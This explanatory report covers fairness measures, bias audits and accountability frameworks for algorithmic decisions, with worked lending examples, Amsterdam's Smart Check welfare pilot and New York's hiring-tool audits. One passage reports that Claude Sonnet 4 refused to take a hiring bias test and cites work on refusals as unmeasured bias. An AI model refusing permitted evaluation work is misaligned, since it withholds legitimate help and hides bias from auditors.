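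This explains the difference but doesn't justify it. Chouldechova considers a rule under which a court gives the maximum sentence to everyone rated higher-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who don't reoffend, the average sentences of Black and white defendants would differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If that gap were 12 months, Black defendants who don't reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who don't.

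She also calculated that, if the predictive value stayed at the white defendants' level, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the white rate would mean rating as low risk about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who would reoffend. Letting the predictive values differ slightly allows a much wider range of error rates, and she thinks this may sometimes be the best choice. One way is to use a different cut-off for each group, but Green (2021) notes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that American antidiscrimination law would generally bar departures from equal predictive value.

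These figures are all based on arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police were more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the true reoffending rates would be closer together than 51 and 39 per cent, and COMPAS could look well calibrated while overstating the risk of Black defendants. Neither side's measure would reveal this, because both rely on the same arrest records.

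### Choosing a measure and answering for it

Since the lender can't satisfy every measure, passing one of them doesn't show that its model is fair. Someone has to choose which measure to give priority and explain the choice to the people who lose by it. For the two groups of 1,000, the lender could argue that a flag means the same in both, and that it can't spare the first group's good payers without approving many more defaulters. A consumer group could reply that those good payers are being penalised for their neighbours' defaults. The equations show the consequences of each side's preference, but not which side is right. Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to resolve the conflict.

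The lender should choose its fairness measure before it sees the results. Otherwise it could calculate all the measures and report whichever the model passes. It should also give the regulator the results for the measures it didn't choose, as they show who is worse off because of its choice.

The law often leaves the choice of fairness measure open. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note that the Act tells organisations to avoid discriminatory effects but does not specify a measure. They propose a public dashboard where companies would publish several fairness measures for each protected group, based on a yearly self-assessment. A flag would show whether anyone had audited the figures. This would make the choice visible, but someone would still need to ask a company that assesses itself why it made that choice.

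Whoever asks will also need to know how reliable the figures are. Suppose the lender refuses 10 per cent of good payers overall, but 4 of the 20 good payers (20 per cent) who are immigrant women over 60. Even if the model treated these women like everyone else, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of it refusing at least 4 of them. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and identify the smallest disparity that the data could reveal. The lender should report this minimum detectable disparity too, because finding no significant difference among 20 people is very weak evidence that none exists.

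### Measuring bias in language models

An auditor can count a credit model's errors because the model makes one kind of decision. Language models do many tasks, such as writing letters, answering questions and ranking candidates, and researchers have built dozens of tests for bias in these tasks. Buyers increasingly ask which model scores best, and New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) examines whether different tests give comparable results, using ten tests of gender bias about occupations on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2.

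Eight of the tests detected bias. The other two use direct questions about stereotypes, which the models nearly always answered neutrally, with words such as "unknown" or "equal". But the eight tests ranked the models inconsistently by how biased they were. Agreement between the rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), below the average of 0.12 expected from random rankings.

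The models might have been too similar to rank, so Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller ones. The two halves of several tests then agreed more closely, but the tests still didn't agree with one another. They most likely measure different things. However, each test had only 12 to 40 items, and the study couldn't rule out weak agreement between tests.

Even the direction of the bias depended on the task. When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they mostly favoured women, and in a similar test of social class they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. When they wrote freely, they tended to follow the usual stereotypes. An employer that wants to screen applicants with a model should therefore test it on screening, because a good score for its stories or reference letters could be misleading.

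One of the ten models, Claude Sonnet 4, refused to take the hiring test, so the researchers left it out of the rankings. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) treats refusals as a gap in tests that score only the content of an answer. If a model refuses more often when a question concerns one group, people in that group get less help, but the test records no bias.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested for bias by varying the names of politicians, countries and companies in otherwise controlled texts. Their audit produced 1.9 billion data points. The models favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, Western and wealthier countries over the Global South, and Western companies over others. They also penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms. Training models to follow instructions reduced these biases, while larger models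 had stronger ones. With an audit this large, the differences are unlikely to be noise, but some are more objectionable than others. Most people would want a model that summarises the news to treat politicians of both sides alike. There is less agreement that it should treat arms makers like other companies, and more data wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

### Injustice outside the model

Some critics think that all these measures assess the wrong thing. Green argues that they examine a single decision in isolation from the inequality around it. A college that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores treats like cases alike, but if Black applicants went to worse schools, it passes that disadvantage on. In the lender's example, the measures take default rates of 40 and 20 per cent as given, without accounting for why they differ. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) adds that breaking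 results down by group doesn't address how organisations collected the data or defined the outcome, either of which can build in inequality.

Green proposes changing the situation instead of choosing between measures, by reducing either the inequality that exists before the decision or the harm that follows from an unfavourable one. The mathematical conflict would disappear if the two groups had equal default rates, and would remain but matter less if a flag did less harm. Chouldechova mentions a risk score in the American federal courts that is meant to direct people to help with staying out of trouble, so a high score can bring a benefit. The lender could similarly offer the people it flags a smaller loan or a later payment date.

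*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) replies that fairness measures already detect structural injustice, though researchers haven't described them that way. On this view, a measure shows whether a system departs from a pattern that some theory of justice requires, such as equal shares or enough for everyone. A measure without a stated theory shows only a difference, so researchers have to state the theory first.

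The health-cost study supports part of this reply. Obermeyer and colleagues found unequal access to care by measuring, but only because they compared the scores with illness instead of cost. They had to decide that extra care should go to the sickest patients, which is a view about justice. Measurement can also support Green's programme, because checking whether a reform has narrowed the gap in default rates requires recording those rates by group.

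An analyst can use a causal model to try to account for the history in the measurement. She draws a diagram of what influences what, for instance employer discrimination affecting income and income affecting default, and estimates what an applicant's record would have been without the discrimination. Kusner and Loftus recommend this approach but acknowledge that many diagrams can fit the same data, so the analyst has to defend the one she uses.

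The critics are right that a model can pass every test its owner chose and still help to maintain an injustice. The lender must still test the model, because a refused applicant can object to its errors whatever caused the difference in default rates. It is also fair to ask the lender to justify its label, its measure and how it treats the people it flags. But the lender can't justify the decisions of employers who turned some of those people down, and a regulator that supervises only lenders has no power to question those employers.

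## How the components depend on and conflict with one another

A regulator questioning our lender needs an account of what the lender did and standards to judge it by. Transparency and explainability provide the account. The standards are robustness, meaning the model should keep performing as specified, and fairness, meaning its decisions shouldn't differ between groups without a good reason. Measuring bias requires both the account and a standard, because the regulator uses the lender's records to work out how far the lending decisions depart from that standard.

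As with robustness, a system can meet a standard of fairness without anyone being accountable for it. Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants who would repay at the same low rate in every group, but the lender operates from abroad, beyond any authority's reach. If the rates diverge next year, no one will be able to find out why or make the lender stop.

Suppose a domestic lender's model wrongly refuses 20 per cent of immigrants who would repay and 7 per cent of other applicants who would repay. When the regulator asks why, the lender hands over its records, admits that it trained the model on too few immigrants, compensates the people it refused, pays a fine and replaces the model. The lender is accountable even though its model was biased, but without a standard of fairness the regulator would have had no reason to object to the higher rate of wrongful refusals for immigrants.

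A harder case is a lender that answers every question about its discriminatory decisions, pays the fine each year and changes nothing. It meets the narrow definition of accountability, though many people would say accountability has failed if the same people keep being harmed in the same way. The simplest reply is that the consequences are too light. A regulator with the power to withdraw the lender's licence could do that instead of fining it again.

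Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reached a similar division from an engineering perspective. They matched eight qualities expected of AI in policy documents with four kinds of technical tool. They judged auditing tools pivotal to accountability and explanation tools helpful, but drew no direct link between accountability and tools for fairness or safety. The matching is based on their judgement, and they accept that others might draw the links differently.

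A component's role can change from one inquiry to another. American lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing credit, so a regulator checking whether a lender has done so treats the explanation as the conduct being judged. The account is then the records showing how the lender produced those reasons.

### Accountability in three official frameworks

Official frameworks list most of the same components but differ on where accountability belongs. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group it had appointed, set out seven requirements, including accountability, transparency, technical robustness and safety, and fairness. Accountability covers auditability and redress for people whom a system harms. The group also writes that accountability "complements the above requirements" and is closely linked to fairness, in a passage quoted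 in PANELFIT's *Accountability*, a page of guidance from a European research project.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, recommends that those who build or run AI systems be accountable, according to their roles, for the systems' proper functioning and for respecting its other four AI principles (*Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In May 2024 it moved its provisions on risk management and traceability from the robustness principle to the accountability principle. Traceability means keeping records of data, processes and decisions so that people can analyse a system's results and answer questions about them.

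Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, re-sorted 74 types of requirement in national AI rules that they had sorted under the OECD's principles before the revision. The share under accountability rose to 32 per cent, largely at the expense of robustness, although the national rules hadn't changed. A count of how many rules concern "accountability" therefore means little unless the term is defined.

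The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One of its chapters, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), combines accountability and transparency into one characteristic of trustworthy AI. In the chapter's diagram, this characteristic is beside all the others because it relates to each of them. Validity and reliability, which include robustness, are underneath as the base. NIST holds that accountability requires transparency. It adds that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that people will struggle to tell whether an opaque one is.

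| Framework | Current version | Place of accountability | Where record-keeping belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Guidelines of 2019, with a checklist from 2020 | One of seven requirements | Transparency |
| OECD | Revised in May 2024 | Responsibility for respecting the other principles | Accountability |
| NIST | Version 1.0 of 2023, under revision | Joined to transparency and related to every other characteristic | Accountability and transparency |

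NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) may change soon. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the American institute to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The characteristic "fair, with harmful bias managed" may survive, but the passages on fairness seem more likely to change than those on robustness.

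The OECD's arrangement best fits the distinction between accounts and standards, because it gives the actor something to be accountable for. But all three frameworks do little to establish a forum. The OECD wants organisations to be able to respond to inquiries but doesn't specify whose. The European checklist is a self-assessment, and NIST's framework is voluntary. A lender could follow any of them carefully without anyone having the power to question it.

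The frameworks recognise that the components can conflict. NIST observes that an analysis can reveal and measure a trade-off, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* is stricter. It says that whoever decides on a trade-off should document it, answer for it and keep reviewing it, and that if no acceptable trade-off exists, the system shouldn't go ahead in that form. A lender can follow this advice only if it knows which conflicts it could avoid. Some conflicts result from the mathematics, while others arise only with certain models, explanation methods or data.

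### Explanations that change when the decision doesn't

A lender can have a robust model and still give unstable reasons. For example, a lender might add 0.6 times an applicant's debt ratio to 0.4 times her late-payment rate, and refuse her if the total is 0.50 or more. It might explain each refusal by comparing the applicant with a reference customer whose debt ratio is 0.50 and late-payment rate is 0.35. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.60 and a late-payment rate of 0.50 scores 0.56, while the reference customer scores 0.44. Her debts and her late payments each account for 0.06 of the difference.

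If her debt ratio were 0.61, debt would contribute 0.066 and become the main reason for her refusal. If her late-payment rate were 0.51 instead, late payments would contribute 0.064 and become the main reason. Her score would be about 0.565 either way, well above the threshold. A tiny difference in her file would therefore change the reason given in a letter with room for only one. The lender can deal with this by listing both reasons whenever their contributions are nearly equal.

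Explanations based on slopes can change much more. A slope measures how fast the score responds to a very small change in a feature. Suppose a model's score depends on income, *x*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

f(x) = 0.56 + 0.001 sin(1000x)

The score always stays between 0.559 and 0.561, so the model is very stable. But its slope is cos(1000*x*), which can go from 1 to −1 when *x* changes by about 0.003. One applicant would learn that more income strongly raises her risk, while another with almost the same income would learn that it strongly lowers hers. A real credit model is unlikely to look like this, but the example proves that a stable score doesn't guarantee a stable slope.

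Shapley values that use a fixed reference customer are safer, because each one is an average of differences between two scores. If a small change in the applicant's file can never move any of these scores by more than δ, it can't move the difference between two of them, or an average of such differences, by more than 2δ. With a δ of 0.001, no feature's contribution can change by more than 0.002. Robust decisions therefore conflict with robust explanations under some explanation methods, but not all.

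But the stable method has a drawback. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an applicant can't reliably learn from attributions of this kind whether earning more would help her. A slope addresses that question, but only for changes that may be too small to matter to her. The lender would do better to report a realistic change that reverses the decision by a clear margin, and to rerun the model with small errors added to her file to check that the advice still holds.

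### Explanations that give away the model

Useful explanations can also disclose what a lender wants to keep secret. The applicant with a debt ratio of 0.60 and a late-payment rate of 0.40 scored 0.52. If the lender's letter gives exact figures, she learns that she would reach the threshold by lowering either her debt ratio to 0.567 or her late-payment rate to 0.35. Each figure gives her a point on the line that separates approval from refusal, and because two points determine a line, she can work out the lender's whole rule from that one letter.

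The same reasoning covers any linear model. If a model has ten features, ten suitable points determine its boundary. Ten refused applicants who each received one exact counterfactual could usually reconstruct the boundary by comparing their letters, even if the lender never told anyone a score. This conflict between exact explanations and secrecy can be proved. If a model's boundary is complicated, each letter reveals only one point on it, and a rival would need many more.

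The lender can reduce this conflict by giving less exact figures. Our applicant earns £2,500 a month, so she needed to cut her debt payments by a little over £83. The lender could tell her that a cut of £100 would have been enough. This is true and more practical for her, and it gives a competitor only a range instead of an exact value. Enough rounded letters would still narrow the range, so a simple model can't stay secret indefinitely from customers who pool their results. But keeping a ten-feature model secret may not be worth much to the lender anyway.

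Transparency and explainability can conflict with privacy. A lender might explain why it refused a loan by describing a past borrower with a similar file who defaulted. The comparison is easy to understand, but it discloses the borrower's financial history to an applicant who may recognise her. The lender can avoid this by using an invented borrower, provided it says so. The *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide by the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI to documenting machine learning systems, gives a similar example. Publishing the scans behind a medical image model would make the model more transparent but violate the patients' privacy.

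Even group statistics can reveal information about individuals. Suppose the lender reports that its model wrongly flagged 4 of 20 immigrant women over 60 in its test data. It then adds another such woman, who repaid her loan, reruns the same model, and reports 5 of 21. Anyone who knows whose record it added now knows that the model flagged her.

A standard privacy protection is to add a small random number to each published count. If that number is usually no more than two, the rate of wrong refusals usually moves by up to about 0.2 percentage points among all 900 good payers, but by up to 10 points among the 20 women. A true rate of 20 per cent for the women could then appear as anything from 10 to 30. NIST warns more generally that when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy and so affect judgements about fairness. The added noise most obscures the lender's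 treatment of the smallest groups, which also need the protection most. A regulator with confidential access to the true counts could avoid this problem, but the public would see only the altered counts.

### Openness, manipulation and unequal accuracy

Publishing a model can make it less robust. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) note in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that information about how a system works can help people attack it. The Kenyan trial of phone-based credit scoring confirmed this, but models designed to resist manipulation lost much less accuracy. Ghalme and colleagues also found that secrecy could cause errors. These results make the conflict between transparency and robustness look much less inevitable. Its severity depends on how the lender builds its model and how much applicants already know.

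Making a model harder to manipulate can put one group at a disadvantage if the information that is easiest to fake matters most for that group. Suppose the lender counts the balance in an applicant's bank account on the day she applies. An applicant can inflate it by borrowing from a friend for an afternoon. The lender therefore trains its model on applications with balances raised at random, and the model learns to ignore the balance.

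The balance added little for people with long credit histories, but it was one of the few useful facts in the files of recent immigrants, who have no local credit history. The lender might test both versions on 500 people from each group.

| | Errors with the balance | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 60 (12%) | 65 (13%) |
| Recent immigrants | 75 (15%) | 110 (22%) |

The gap in error rates grows from 3 percentage points to 9. The overall error rate rises from 13.5 to 17.5 per cent, and immigrants bear most of the increase. A lender might accept a higher overall error rate in exchange for a model that is hard to cheat, but it wouldn't notice the wider gap if it tested only for robustness or reported only overall accuracy.

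This outcome is not mathematically inevitable. The lender could ask recent immigrants for a year of rent receipts, which are harder to fake than one day's balance and might predict repayment just as well. If no such information exists, the lender must choose between a model that some people will cheat and one that misjudges more newcomers. It should report the errors for each group under both versions, so that a forum can see whom its choice harms.

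Robustness can also help people judge fairness. A difference between groups might reflect which past cases happened to be in the training data. If so, another equally accurate model wouldn't show it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained many models on random samples of the same records and found that, once they accounted for this arbitrariness, predictions on most standard fairness datasets were close to fair, even before they applied any method of making the models fairer. So before the lender gives up accuracy to remove a disparity, it should check that the disparity persists when it retrains the model. And if the lender happened to pick a model with no disparity when most of the alternatives have one, a disparity may appear after the next update.

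### Fairness in a new population

A model that treats groups equally in one place may not do so in another, even if its rule and its accuracy for each kind of person stay the same. Suppose our lender's model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of employees who would repay and 25 per cent of self-employed people who would repay, whatever their country of birth. In the city where the lender tested it, a fifth of the good payers in each group are self-employed. The rate of wrong refusals is therefore

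0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%

both for people born in the country and for people born abroad. The lender reports equal treatment, and it is right.

It then opens a branch in a town where many immigrants run small businesses. There, 60 per cent of the good payers born abroad are self-employed, compared with 20 per cent of those born in the country. The rate stays at 9 per cent for people born in the country but rises for immigrants to

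0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%

The fairness result depended on both the model and its applicants, so it could change at the new branch even though the auditor who approved the model in the city made no mistake and the lender changed nothing. The result would have carried over if the mix of occupations had been the same, or if the model had judged both occupations equally well. The lender could look for this weakness before opening the branch by checking error rates within occupations as well as between groups.

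A change in default rates can make some loss of fairness unavoidable. Suppose two groups have the same default rate, and a model has equal error rates and equal predictive values for both. If a recession raises the default rate in only one group, Chouldechova's equation means that the model can't keep both measures equal unless it refuses no good payers. Adapting the model to the recession wouldn't remove this limit, so the lender has to choose which measure to keep equal.

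Bias found in one place can also appear in others. The American health-cost algorithm showed the same kind of bias among millions of patients as at the hospital first studied, because its label, medical cost, was wrong for the same reason in many places. A local test is therefore better evidence about other places when the tester knows what caused the result. The regulator could expect a flaw in the label to appear at every branch, but would need to test again in each town if equality depended on the local mix of jobs.

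### Whether explanations reveal unfairness

An explanation can make some kinds of discrimination obvious. Mei and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that depends on a protected attribute. If an applicant learns that the lender would have approved her had she been a man, she can recognize the discrimination without statistical analysis. They contrast this with a refusal based on a poor credit history, which an applicant might accept as sound.

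A poor credit history can be a true and seemingly respectable reason for a decision and still be part of an unfair pattern. An accurate explanation of one Black patient's low score from the health-cost algorithm would have included her low medical costs. Neither she nor her doctor would have had much reason to object, since the bias showed only when many patients were compared.

Explanations thus help most to show whether a model uses a particular feature, as in Yadav and colleagues' experiment with a decision tree that used sex. An auditor couldn't have learned from a few explanations whether that tree wrongly refused more women than men. She would have needed to compare the decisions and outcomes for many people of each sex, which she could have done without any explanations.

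People also have to interpret the explanations they receive. Mei and colleagues warn that explanations which don't reflect causes, such as maps of the inputs associated with a result, could persuade critics to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. They also cite research in which explanations lowered trust when users found them hard to follow. Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works. A good explanation of an unfair model should make people trust the model less. To find out whether explanations help loan officers, the lender would have to give them a mixture of fair and unfair decisions, with and without explanations, and count how many of each they overturned. If the officers overturned more of both kinds when given explanations, the explanations would have made them more suspicious but no better at recognising unfairness.

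An organisation that can choose which true facts to put in an explanation can make an unfair model look fair. Statistics on outcomes are a useful check, because the organisation can't alter them by rewording its explanations.

Mei and colleagues want explanations to suit their readers and be as comprehensive as necessary, but an applicant might learn very little from a letter that lists all ten features and how they interact. The lender can give her two reasons and keep the full list for an auditor, who should check that the two reasons are representative.

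### Testing for bias without knowing who is in which group

Every comparison between groups requires information about who belongs to each group. This requirement follows from the definitions of the fairness measures, so better software won't remove it.

Yet the law often restricts this information because organisations can use it to discriminate. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, religion or health, with listed exceptions. This prohibition doesn't cover sex or age, so a European lender can usually test for differences between men and women more easily than between ethnic groups. Country of birth isn't listed either, though it can reveal ethnic origin. In the United States, lending rules generally bar lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, but require many mortgage lenders to collect this information so that regulators can look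 for discrimination.

A lender that can't ask applicants where they were born might guess from their surnames or addresses. Suppose that among the 900 good payers, the model wrongly refused 40 of the 600 born in the country (6.7 per cent) and 60 of the 300 born abroad (20 per cent). The lender guesses each person's group from their address. It misclassifies 10 per cent of those born in the country and 20 per cent of those born abroad, and its mistakes are unrelated to whom the model refused.

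| | Actual group | Guessed group |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 40 of 600 (6.7%) | 48 of 600 (8.0%) |
| Born abroad | 60 of 300 (20.0%) | 52 of 300 (17.3%) |

The apparent gap is 9.3 percentage points instead of 13.3, because each guessed group contains some members of the other. The lender could correct for this if it knew how often its guesses were wrong, but the mistakes may not be random. If the model also uses addresses, immigrants who live in immigrant districts may be both easier to identify and more likely to be refused. The guesses could then exaggerate the gap, and the lender couldn't tell by how much without knowing some people's actual groups.

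The EU's AI Act partly resolves the conflict between protecting sensitive data and using it to detect bias. Article 10 lets providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be sufficient, and they must delete the protected data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In the text adopted in 2024, the permission covers providers but not deployers, so a lender that bought its model couldn't rely on it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers.

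The Act's safeguards also make accountability harder. A provider that uses the permission may not pass the protected data to other parties or give them access. This protects the people in the dataset, but it also prevents the provider from using the same permission to let a private auditor repeat its calculation. Toreini and colleagues note more generally that making a system easier to audit usually reduces privacy.

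Fairness can be tested without giving everyone involved access to the data. An independent body could collect people's ethnicity through a voluntary survey, match it to the lender's decisions and return only the error rates. The lender would never see anyone's answer, but people who distrust lenders might decline to take part, which would leave the sample unrepresentative. Alternatively, a provider that lawfully holds the data could use a zero-knowledge proof to show an auditor that it had calculated the rates correctly, without transferring any records. Kroll and colleagues' methods and later systems for proving fairness make such proofs practical for simple models.

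The proved part of this conflict is only that someone has to know or estimate which group each person belongs to. It need not be the loan officer or the team that trains the model, and the regulator need not see individual records. The law can therefore forbid lenders from using ethnicity in their decisions and still require someone to test those decisions by ethnicity. If the law bars everyone from holding this information, neither a refused applicant who suspects discrimination nor a lender that treats every group equally can reliably prove their case.

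## What happened when the components were put into practice

Amsterdam checked Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, for unequal treatment before and during a live trial. Because the city knew applicants' nationality and sex, it could run checks that many private lenders can't. It also chose a model that people could read, consulted welfare recipients and gave journalists the code, but the model still failed. New York City has tried to control hiring tools with far fewer safeguards, mainly a published statistic, and Rotterdam used a welfare model for four years with hardly any of the safeguards Amsterdam used.

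### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints MIT Technology Review's account of what the city did next, based on the magazine's investigation with the newspaper Trouw and the journalism group Lighthouse Reports.

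When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to make the caseworker's decision, flagging fewer people while catching a larger share of the applications with serious errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

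The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separately learned score for each feature, so staff can see which features raised an applicant's total. It used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided proxies for ethnicity such as postcodes. Applicants who scored above 0.56 would go to the investigators.

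The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 welfare recipients and their representatives, opposed it. The city removed age and some other features in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council still called for the project to end. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so putting everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate. The council could only advise, and the city continued the project.

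In May 2022 the city tested the first version on recent applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were correct. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this version's treatment of Dutch and foreign applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
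|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, foreigners were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people who needed no investigation, they were about 70 per cent more likely. The figures differ because, in these data, only about 40 per cent of the foreigners needed no investigation, compared with 53 per cent of the Dutch. A foreigner who needed no investigation would therefore have had reason to prefer the second measure. Dutch applicants could have objected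 on a third measure, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong.

The developers then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the opposite cases. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and errors, and the gap between the two groups almost vanished by the city's measure. However, the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and foreign applicants, and between full-time parents and other people. The city's tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, so the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023.

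| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version | Not Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted version, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to the threshold. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. If 7 per cent of new applicants needed investigation and applicants otherwise resembled the training cases, the odds behind each score would have to be divided by about 13. A score of 0.56, or odds of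 1.27 to 1, would then mean odds of about 0.1 to 1, a probability of roughly 9 per cent. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, or 80 people. If the rate for women was 22 per cent higher, the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 of them, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, chance would produce the same percentage gap only about one time in thirty. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

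The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. To support the performance claim, the city would have needed caseworkers to assess the same applications independently. MIT Technology Review reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' first check, which left no independent assessments to compare it with. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, supports Lighthouse Reports' account because it describes staff checking the model's flags afterwards.

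That entry also shows how a public register can mislead. It marks Smart Check as out of use but, as last edited in September 2025, still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot. A resident would read there that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do and judges applications better, but would find nothing about the pilot's results.

### Whether Amsterdam was right to stop

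In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council backed him the following April. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. This is close to what Bovens meant by accountability, because an official expected a forum to question him and changed course. But the council had learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work and just before the pilot.

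Smart Check had four of the five components. Outsiders could inspect it, people could understand how it worked, and the city measured its bias against a fairness standard it could defend. It lacked robustness, but nobody could have found that out without testing it on new applicants. The testing and political oversight stopped a bad model after a few months, so on this reading the safeguards worked. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

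Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks it used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend on an idea that was bad from the start. He had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave some groups, such as migrant women, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The pilot gave him some support, because Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without, and the city hadn't checked for this. Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can establish discrimination only after it has happened, so preventing it means dealing with its causes. She finds it hard to say whether governments should therefore give up such algorithms altogether.

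De Koning wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, objects that the city chose to return to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Berkers is right that the city held the model to a stricter standard than its staff, which is a reason to examine the caseworkers as closely. It is a weak reason to keep the model, because the model did no better than they did.

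### New York's published audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers may use such a tool only if they ensure it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. The auditor must be independent, the audit must be less than a year old, and its results must be public. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

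The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the selection rate for one race or gender category divided by the highest rate for any category. A ratio below 0.8 falls short of American employment guidance. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on the result, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), so the employer can publish it and keep using the audited tool, subject to other laws against discrimination.

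The law provides a measure of bias and some transparency, but no standard of fairness. The ratio doesn't show whether the tool rejected good candidates, and a rejected candidate can't learn from it why she was rejected. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore both follow the rules and produce reports that are hard to compare.

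For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked up 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this. An employer that decides its recruiters, not its software, make the choice does not have to post an audit. Outsiders cannot tell such an employer from one that is ignoring the law, so anywhere from none to all of the 373 could be violating it.

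An employer that dislikes its impact ratio also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Candidates are badly placed to object. Consumer Reports and its research partners concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

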